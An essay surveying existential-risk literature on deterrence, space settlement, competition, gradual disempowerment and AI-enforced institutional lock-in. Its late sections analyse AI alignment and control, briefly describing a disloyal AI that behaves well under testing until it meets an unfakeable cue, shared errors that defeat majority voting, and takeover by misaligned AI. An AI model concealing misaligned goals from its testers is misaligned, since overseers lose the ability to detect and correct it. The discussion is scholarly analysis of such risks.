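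Whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much of it there is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled this effect in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. For example, an invader can find a gap in a long border guarded by a small army, but a large enough army can guard the whole border.

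A simplified version of the software case shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders, searching independently, are equally likely to find each one. Defenders repair whatever they find. Attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attackers succeed |
|---|---|
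| 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

If AI made searching much easier for both sides, the program would first become far less safe and then far safer. The later gain in safety depends on the number of flaws not growing. If programmers kept adding new code, or biologists kept discovering new ways to alter a virus, defenders would have to start searching again.

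A civilisation that relied on defence alone would need defence to beat attack in every field that could produce an existential catastrophe. If there were 20 such fields and defence had an independent 95 per cent chance of winning in each, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of winning in all of them. The defences would also have to be in place before anyone attacked, and be cheap enough for poor countries, since a disease could take hold wherever people were unprotected. They would also have to avoid helping attackers. A shield that stopped nearly all missiles, for example, would make a first strike safer for the country that owned it.

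Nuclear weapons already fail this test. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through.

If attack is very easy, improving defences might make matters worse before it makes them better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because both states arm heavily and any war is large. A bigger offensive advantage makes war likely but also quicker and less destructive. That last result is doubtful for weapons that could kill most of humanity, since even a quick war with them would be very destructive.

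History offers limited reassurance. Death rates in war show no obvious long-run trend, which the writer Maxwell Tabarrok took as evidence that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. If attack became easier, for example, states might spend more on deterrence, and deaths could stay level while the danger grew.

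### How long can deterrence hold?

Fear of retaliation has helped to keep states from using nuclear weapons on one another. Suppose the chance of deterrence failing is 0.1 per cent a year, the rate the Stern Review assumed for extinction. A failure would be unlikely in any one century, but the chance of one within 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000).

The true rate could be much higher. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack, as we would expect if the rate were 0.1 per cent a year. But a run that long would still have a 44 per cent chance if the rate were 1 per cent a year, and a 5 per cent chance if it were 3.6 per cent.

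A failure of deterrence need not be an existential catastrophe, and this matters a great deal over a few centuries. Caplan guesses that the chance of lasting world totalitarianism within a thousand years is 25 per cent if the world is one country, but 0.1 per cent if there are as many countries as now. Suppose that a world government would prevent every war between great powers, that deterrence would otherwise fail at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and that all other risks would be the same. Keeping many countries would then be safer over the thousand years if fewer than about 29 per cent of failures were existential catastrophes. For nuclear war, the share is probably well below that. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 1 in 1,000.

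Over a billion years the comparison no longer helps, because deterrence would break down about a million times. For civilisation to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, each breakdown could have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of being existential. Independent powers would therefore have to make breakdowns far rarer over time, or make their weapons incapable of ending civilisation. Deudney's proposals for mutual restraint aim to do both.

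Deterrence would also have to survive changes in technology. It works only while each side believes that enough of its rival's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and sensors that could locate submarines would weaken that belief. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker nobody can identify, and a country struck by an engineered disease might never learn who released it.

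### Would settling space help?

People who live far enough apart might survive each other's disasters. If five self-sufficient settlements on different worlds each had an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction per century, the chance of all five failing in the same century would be 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. If the survivors always replaced lost settlements before the next century began, civilisation would have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

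Most of that safety comes from replacing lost settlements. Without replacement, the last of the five would fail after about 23,000 years on average, compared with 10,000 years for a single settlement. If each replacement took ten centuries on average, the risk of losing all five would be about 3 in a million per century, roughly 300 times too high for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

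Like other safeguards, spreading out can't reduce the total risk below the risk of a common cause destroying every settlement at once. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the total would be just over 1 in 10,000 however many settlements there were, and civilisation would be expected to last about a million years. Ord concludes in *The Precipice* that spreading out alone can't achieve existential security.

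| Danger | Would a settlement on another planet escape? |
|---|---|
| Asteroid impact or giant eruption | Yes |
| Engineered disease | Perhaps, if a long voyage served as quarantine and nobody carried the disease there on purpose |
| War between great powers | Only if the settlement stayed out of it |
| Totalitarian ideology | Not reliably, since ideas travel by radio |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | Probably not, since it could build spacecraft |
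| Vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of the present state of physics, spreading at almost the speed of light) | No |

The dangers that settlers would escape most easily are mostly natural ones, which contribute little to the estimates for this century. This is one reason Thorstad doubts that settlement could end the time of perils. Engineered disease and advanced AI, which worry pessimists most, could reach settlers on other planets. A self-sufficient settlement may also come too late to help a civilisation that faces a 20 per cent risk every century.

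The timing matters less for the very long run, because a settlement founded a thousand years from now could still protect people for millions of years afterwards. Settlements around other stars would also be harder to reach than any on Mars. An invasion fleet might need decades or centuries to arrive, and a disease that killed its carriers quickly would never get there. Even vacuum decay would eventually have limits, because the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. But that will take roughly 150 billion years, so it offers no protection on the timescale that matters here.

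Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expansion into space would add more danger than it removed. Deudney shares Ord's worry that asteroid deflection could be misused, and argues that settlements with their own interests would have reasons to threaten one another. Arms control would become harder because inspectors could not easily visit distant bases, where people might also develop organisms or machines banned on Earth. Settlers whose air came from a central supply would be easy to rule by force. Over many generations, settlers might change so much that they and people on Earth no longer saw each other as fellow humans. Deudney therefore favours using space mainly to protect the Earth, and giving up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

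Deudney's objections are strongest within the solar system, where rivals could reach one another but might not be able to inspect or govern one another. Greater distance makes both attack and policing harder. A reader of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) points out that vacuum decay might let people with very few resources destroy everything unless someone policed every settlement. If so, dispersal would increase the danger, since each new settlement would be another place where it could begin. Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, so a civilisation would have good reason to find out before spreading across the galaxy.

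### What would competition select for?

Even if independent powers never destroyed one another, they would still compete, and over long periods competition could change their nature. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes this danger. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most successors, which need not be what anyone enjoys or values. Bostrom imagines a population of minds running on computers, able to copy themselves and to replace parts of their thinking with modules they buy. Those that gave up play, love and leisure might do more work and make more copies. In the worst case, the most efficient workers would not be conscious, and a technologically advanced economy would continue with nobody to benefit from it.

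By the definition used so far, that would be an existential catastrophe even though nothing had collapsed. It could also result from small differences in growth. Suppose two powers start out equal, but one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other spends a little more on art and care and grows by 1.9 per cent. The first would be less than three times as large after 1,000 years, but about 18,000 times as large after 10,000 years.

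No economy could keep that up for 10,000 years, so the race might end while the slower power still had a useful share of the resources. The outcome would then depend on whether the faster power could take that share by force. Defence would therefore protect people's lives and also let a society keep values that made it less productive.

Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of competition often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as when two states build huge arsenals that both would rather do without. Everyone has a reason to agree to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. In the second, holding some values gives an advantage in competition over holding others.

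The usual reply to the second problem is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, and then use the power differently. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else could not copy this without destroying it. They could not bargain with the locust either, because it wants to burn galaxies.

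People with good values could also face more ordinary disadvantages. They may refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, and stop to consider whether a winning strategy is cruel. Carlsmith also doubts that we can infer from the success of liberal societies over the past century which political systems would win in the long run.

Preventing locusts from arising or growing powerful would require limits on the kinds of agents people may create, and perhaps on reproduction, settlement or military growth. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom similarly concluded that only a singleton could control evolution for long. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of such restraint, but it frightens him because the authority enforcing it could become tyrannical or stagnate.

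How much restraint is needed depends partly on the physics of war in space. The reader who raised vacuum decay thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence would have the advantage, and that letting locusts loose would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such claims. The 80 per cent is one person's guess, and the 20 per cent also assumes that people with good values would claim enough territory before the locusts did.

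Beren Millidge offers a different reply in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values?* (2026), arguing that competition created much of what people value. Plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean for a very long time, but no one species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its advantage and keeps many species alive. Millidge argues that friendship, fairness and anger at cheats also arose through competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't.

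Millidge lists conditions for this to work. The competitors must have roughly equal power, so that the rest can unite against a bully. They must meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and have something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, which is why people rely on general rules such as "do not steal". Advanced AI systems might break several of these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than others, two could merge instead of trading, and some might calculate well enough not to need general rules.

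Millidge's examples show that competition can preserve variety and cooperation, which is a good answer to the fear that everything would become identical. They are less reassuring about kindness, because cooperation among equals gives nobody a reason to look after those who have nothing to offer, and wild ecosystems are both diverse and full of suffering. Carlsmith likewise suggests that a future of unrestrained competition might resemble nature today, and that consciousness might survive in it if all sufficiently intelligent minds are conscious, though nobody knows whether they are.

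### Would states still need their citizens?

Competition could also turn existing institutions against the people they serve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that people influence these institutions partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as employees and customers. If AI took over their work, people would lose this influence, and voting and consumer choice might weaken as well, even if no AI system seized power.

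Rivalry makes the problem worse. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, and one that kept spending heavily on its citizens might fall behind a rival that spent the money on computers and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the world but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. They think disempowerment could become irreversible, because machines would increasingly shape the economy, culture and politics together, and people who lost influence over one would find it harder to resist losing influence over the others.

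*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax that income. The essay also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. It guesses that everyone losing power while AI reliably does what its owners want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

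This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but it leaves most of them with little protection. A future in which a few owners controlled everything forever could still be an existential catastrophe. The reply also relies on there being only a few decision-makers, but the more convincing version of the threat that its author tries to construct involves about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms. In that version, customers come to prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and those who hold out control less and less of the economy. Having more independent powers makes a single tyranny less likely, but it makes it harder for everyone to agree to stop a damaging race.

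People might resist long before that. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens people's loss of power but omit the feedback that would slow it, as people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, and calls this a "social singularity". This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less plausible, but it doesn't make the world safe, because resistance could bring violent conflict, and a country whose citizens successfully limited AI would still have to deal with rivals that hadn't.

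A series of workshops in 2025 and 2026 considered whether a good and stable arrangement could exist after AGI. At the first, in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI responded with a model from evolutionary game theory. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he argued that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

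David Duvenaud, one of the organisers and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, did not think doom was certain but had yet to hear an especially plausible account of how human interests would be respected after AGI. To Duvenaud, the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, announced for Berkeley in May 2026, again included the question of what good stable states people might hope to reach.

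Patell's result is somewhat encouraging, since it means competition between states does not always have to destroy welfare. But states might never reach the equilibrium even if it exists, and a world of two states is very different from a world of many. With only two states, a single breakdown of deterrence would also involve everybody.

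## Could institutions last for millions of years and still correct their mistakes?

Whether one world authority or many independent powers guard a civilisation against existential catastrophe, they must keep doing so for as long as dangerous technologies exist. Alexander Rose points out in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* that some objects have survived that long, but no organisation has. Rose works for the Long Now Foundation, which is building a clock to run for 10,000 years, and he thinks building the clock is easier than creating an institution that lasts as long.

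### How long have institutions lasted?

Most constitutions don't endure, although they are meant to. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. Their average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19 per cent were expected to last 50 years. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

States outlive their constitutions, but not by enough to matter over millions of years, and in two studies they did not become safer with age. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 41 ancient empires lasted a mean of 220 years, and their risk of ending seemed not to depend on their age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) examined hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries, then levelled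 off.

Companies disappear much faster. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets and found that about half disappear every ten years, however old they are. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of these disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8 per cent.

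Some firms survive for centuries. Rose, in *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, describes a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old. About 3,100 of them are Japanese, and 90 per cent of companies that old have no more than 300 employees. Of 1,000 companies over 300 years old, 23 per cent make or sell alcohol. These figures cover only survivors, so they can't show whether being small or selling alcohol helps a company last. Even if every company had the same one-in-two chance of surviving each decade, about one in a million would reach 200 years by luck alone.

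*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) avoids this survivorship bias by using data on every Benedictine abbey that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys lasted 463 years on average, and 17 per cent were still open. About a quarter failed because of problems such as mismanagement or a loss of control. Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and the later seizure of church property, closed 53 per cent. Good governance evidently helped the abbeys to last, but it couldn't protect them from a hostile state, and a single political upheaval could close many at once.

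| Institution | Lifespan | Number of such lifespans in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | 17 years on average | about 59,000 |
| Ancient empires | 220 years on average | about 4,500 |
| Benedictine abbeys | 463 years on average | about 2,200 |
| The Catholic Church | nearly 2,000 years so far | about 500 |

An institution with a constant 1 in 463 chance of ending each year would have about a 1 in 2.4 billion chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 20,000 times lower.

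No single institution has to last that long, however, if each one passes its duties to a successor. France, for example, has remained the same country through many constitutions. But many past handovers were wars or revolutions, and if protective institutions lasted as long as abbeys, a million years would include more than 2,000 handovers. For civilisation to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, each could have no more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe.

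### What could AI change?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions far more durable. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They make three claims about a world that has it:

- People could preserve detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
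- With enough investment, they could build AI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something external stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
- An institution of this kind could keep pursuing its aims for millions of years at the very least, and perhaps for trillions, if most of the world's major powers founded it together and armed it against outside threats.

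These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by stopping nearly all change. They are less sure about trillions of years, which would require space travel and might bring contact with aliens.

Their case begins with the reasons states have fallen. Foreign armies destroy them, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technologies favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Soldiers and officials join a rebellion or refuse to put it down.

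An AI-based world institution might escape all four. It would have no foreign rivals, its software would not age, and an automated army would have no reason to mutiny. Once civilisation reached technological maturity, there would be few new inventions to disrupt it. Ageing may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

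The result is usually called "lock-in", but writers define the term differently. Ord applies it to features of civilisation that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature becomes locked in when great uncertainty about its long-run form gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. Their definition covers rulers who could change their society but never will, human extinction, and the departure of independent space settlers whom nobody could ever again bring under common rules. They acknowledge one drawback, which is that the definition treats a rash decision to fix society for ever the same as a settled view that people have reached after long thought and would still reconsider.

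### Preserving values

Written laws preserve very little of what their authors thought. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about genetic engineering. An institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed hard cases at length with the founders, or perhaps digital copies of the founders' minds, and consult either whenever a new question arose.

Keeping stored data intact is the easy part. If an institution keeps many copies and restores any that differ from the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Storing the copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes. The institution can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer.

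But error correction doesn't protect against changes that happen when everything works properly. An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might alter its goals, which is called value drift. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear as the world changes. Suppose an institution must ensure that all important decisions are democratic, and people later create digital minds that can copy themselves a million times the night before an election. The original instruction doesn't settle how many votes such a mind and its copies should have.

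Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit drift. The institution could often reset its AI systems to versions it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needed. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. Many copies could judge a question separately and take a majority vote. Finnveden and colleagues also raise the concern that some of this treatment might be seriously wrong if AI systems have morally important interests, but they do not try to resolve it.

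Majority voting is very effective against random errors. Suppose 11 copies judge a question and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies are, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. This falls to about once in 740,000 decisions with 21 copies, and to less than once in 10 million with 27. At that last rate, an institution could make one vital decision a year for a million years and probably get them all right.

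As with layers of safeguards, voting cannot correct errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from a flaw that affects every copy. Then 11 copies give the wrong answer just over 1 per cent of the time, and adding another thousand barely helps. An institution making one decision a year would make a shared error about once a century.

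Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share errors because they have the same training and initial values. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies slightly different backgrounds and presenting the evidence to them in different orders. That would help if the errors came from how someone had summarised the evidence, but not if the original system had misunderstood what its founders wanted.

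### Keeping out danger

The strongest version of the claim assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It would then have to survive natural disasters and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

An AI civilisation could survive many natural disasters that would be terrible for people. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, but computers could run on nuclear power or stored energy for a few years. The institution could also spread to other solar systems before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

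To prevent rebellion, it could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about a sixth of present world output within 20 years.

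They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space. People could still criticise it, and vote to change its policies if its founders had allowed for that. The main threat it couldn't control would be an alien civilisation, which it probably wouldn't meet for billions of years.

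### Does the argument depend on solving alignment?

All of this requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their builders intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had solved this problem, known as alignment, when they wrote. They think a stable institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it. Its AI systems would not have to be more intelligent than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster systems that it didn't trust.

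As of late 2026, AI systems can do many of the tasks that such an institution would delegate, but methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect. This suggests that AI may become powerful enough to run an institution before anyone can verify its loyalty, though it doesn't refute a claim about what people could do with enough time. The institution would have time for slow, careful methods only after it had become dominant, and anyone competing for dominance would be tempted to use the fastest AI available.

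Testing could also miss a disloyal system, which might behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them to solve. Finnveden and colleagues would respond by supervising systems closely in unfamiliar situations and examining their internal workings. If neither method found the flaw, every backup would contain it, so resetting the system wouldn't remove it.

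Finnveden and colleagues think a failure to solve alignment is more likely to lead to a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals than to leave the future open. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion that extreme stability is probably feasible *if* people can build AI whose loyalty they can check.

### Would competition keep things changing?

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He agrees technology could remove causes of change such as ageing, natural disasters and the limits of government control. But he thinks competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

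Karnofsky credits this objection to the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, also criticises the philosopher William MacAskill's treatment of the subject. As Karnofsky presents Hanson's view, rivalry would continue and fill the world with beings that spent almost their whole lives working. Karnofsky does not regard this as an open future, because the outcome would be fairly predictable despite the constant struggle. He reserves "true dynamism" for a world that remains free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented both lock-in and unlimited competition.

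Competition might end if one country gained a decisive lead in AI, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements around other stars proved easy to defend. Karnofsky doesn't claim to know whether any of these will happen.

The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's powers back the institution, so the objection does little to weaken it. But the objection does make that assumption harder to satisfy, because a country might want a permanent world order but refuse to join one whose values it would have to accept for ever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that countries could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would solve the problem of trusting one another to keep a promise. Each country would still need to be sure that its partners had not secretly tampered with the systems.

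### How soon could lock-in happen?

MacAskill thinks events with permanent effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. His paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but argues that it could still settle into one state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot.

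MacAskill lists several ways in which the future could settle:

- AI systems could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely.
- Rulers could live for ever, or design their successors to share their values.
- People could alter their own minds so that they never doubted a religion or a party.
- The first groups to claim other star systems could hold them permanently, if defence were much easier than attack.

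A government could start without all the technology it would eventually need. If it secured its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the one before, 17 periods would cover more than a million years. A government with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each period would have about a 42 per cent chance of getting through them all. If its risk of failure started at 5 per cent and halved with each period, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone had the power to determine the future permanently.

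MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He cites the forecasting website Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. His estimate of a third is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, because no civilisation has yet settled into a permanent form.

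Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes an earlier version of this view, in which MacAskill compared society to molten glass that can be shaped until it cools. It questions whether society is unusually easy to shape now and whether history shows a pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity. The case for future lock-in doesn't need that historical pattern, since it relies on technologies that no earlier society had, but it then depends on forecasts about those technologies.

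### Drift or moral progress?

Methods that stop an institution's values from drifting could also stop it from discovering that those values were wrong. One of the checks in *AGI and Lock-in* is to describe a later system's wishes to an earlier version and treat a firm rejection as a sign of drift. MacAskill compares a similar check to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Madison owned slaves all his life. If Americans in 1920 had consulted a copy of his mind from 1789, it might have told them that abolition and votes for women had corrupted the republic. The check would have detected a real change in values, but it could not have shown that the change was for the better.

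Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could block changes that come from learning and reflection. An institution that feared drift enough could even forbid philosophical inquiry, and its values could then survive for millions of years even if they made no sense.

People's confidence in their own values does little to protect them from moral error. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won World War II, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. He concluded that nobody should lock in present Western values either.

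Yet a society has to lock some things in to keep its future open. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that some group would fix society's values permanently, it would almost certainly happen within 10,000 years. To stay open for a million years, a society would have to make such takeovers almost impossible and keep that protection very stable. The problem is to decide what should be hard to change and who should be able to change it.

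### Permanent bans and permanent procedures

A civilisation could permanently ban a few things, such as weapons that could destroy it, and leave everything else open to revision. This would allow a great deal of moral change. But a list of named dangers goes out of date as new technologies appear. A general ban on "any technology that could end civilisation" would cover new inventions, but would give enormous power to whoever interpreted it.

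A permanent rule can also protect an injustice. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment to prevent any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Such a rule could have outlasted the war if an AI system had enforced it.

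Another approach is to fix procedures and leave the goals open. A constitution might require free elections forever without specifying what voters should choose. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

This would work only if the voters could think for themselves. MacAskill points out that a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because the population could consist of beings designed to support the regime. They could hold fair elections every four years and never change anything. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might design new minds to share the views of their time. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may partly depend on new generations who start afresh, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. A permanent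 procedure would therefore need permanent limits on how far anyone could design the electorate.

### How hard should it be to change the rules?

Constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last longer, partly because leaders who can adapt a constitution don't have to overthrow it. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is relatively easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is relatively difficult to amend. Amendments made in a single year tend to change the text only slightly, whereas a new constitution usually differs a great deal from the one it replaces.

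Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, and only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever adopted have lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has lasted because it is easy to change. Changes can also correct moral mistakes. The original text banned Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851.

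Making a rule easy to change is dangerous when the rule prevents an existential catastrophe, because a single foolish majority could repeal it. Norway has a partial safeguard, which The Local explains: parliament can vote on a constitutional amendment only after the election that follows its proposal. This makes the constitution less likely to change because of a passing mood.

A civilisation could extend this delay over several generations. Suppose each generation votes once, every 25 years, on whether to lift a permanent rule. If the rule is vital for safety, each generation has a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly voting to lift it. If it is unjust, each generation has a 60 per cent chance of recognising this and voting to lift it. The table shows what happens if several generations in a row must agree to lift the rule.

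| Generations that must agree in a row | Chance of wrongly lifting a vital rule within a million years | Average time to lift an unjust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically certain | about 40 years |
| 2 | 98% | about 110 years |
| 3 | 4% | about 230 years |
| 4 | 0.04% | about 420 years |

With four generations, the vital rule is almost perfectly safe, and people can still correct the injustice. The delay is short compared with a million years, but many generations would live and die under an unjust rule. The result depends on generations making their mistakes independently, and a lasting ideology could mislead four in a row. If nobody died, there might also be no new generations to ask.

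### Expiry dates

Rules could instead lapse unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. Regular renewal can also preserve knowledge. At the Ise shrine in Japan, builders put up a new wooden temple every 20 years, and Rose observes that this gives each generation of craftsmen a chance to teach the next.

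Renewal can turn into a formality. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Renewal can also fail in a crisis, as when civil wars interrupted the rebuilding of the shrine at Ise for more than a century. A vital safety rule that came up for renewal every 20 years would need 50,000 renewals in a million years, and a deadlock at any one of them could leave civilisation unprotected. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the rule throughout, each renewal could have no more than about a 1 in 475,000 chance of failing.

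Expiry dates therefore suit emergency powers better than basic protections. Officials can ask again for a power to search homes if it lapses by accident, but if a ban on a civilisation-ending weapon lapses, someone may build the weapon before anyone restores the ban.

### Protecting dissent

None of these arrangements would help if nobody were free to say that a rule was wrong. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) criticises MacAskill for giving too little attention to conscience. Conscience matters here because moral reform has often begun with a few people who refused to go along with everyone else. A civilisation could permanently protect such dissenters' right to speak, publish and live differently.

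A right to free speech would need exceptions, because letting anyone publish instructions for making a deadly disease would itself be an existential risk. But a censor who could suppress dangerous knowledge might also suppress evidence that the institution was making a mistake, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had been suppressed. Several independent bodies, including some whose members had no part in running the institution, could review each decision to censor.

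Dissent could also survive without having any effect. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with loyal AI systems would have little reason to silence its critics, because they could not threaten it. It would also have little need to listen to them, since it would no longer depend on people as workers or soldiers.

Dissenters would therefore need a formal power as well as a right to speak. For example, a tenth of the population might be able to force an independent review of any permanent rule once in a generation, followed by a vote. A determined minority could waste a lot of time this way, but finding a serious mistake would be worth it. The greater difficulty is that the AI systems enforcing the rule would have to accept the result, and their builders would have to ensure this before knowing what future dissenters would want to change.

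## Once survival is secure, what still decides how good the future is?

Once an early end is very unlikely, the main open question is how good the future will be. A civilisation could last a billion years with all its institutions working and still be mediocre if it wasted most of its resources, or mistreated some of its members without ever recognising that as wrong.

### The future as a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v*(*t*), is the value humanity produces at that moment. The curve stops at time *τ*, when humanity does. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height *v̄* multiplied by the duration:

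*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* (from 0 to *τ*) = *v̄* × *τ*

The height measures different things under different theories of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is the total happiness at a given time minus the total suffering. Others could include art, knowledge or the state of the environment, or treat inequality as a loss.

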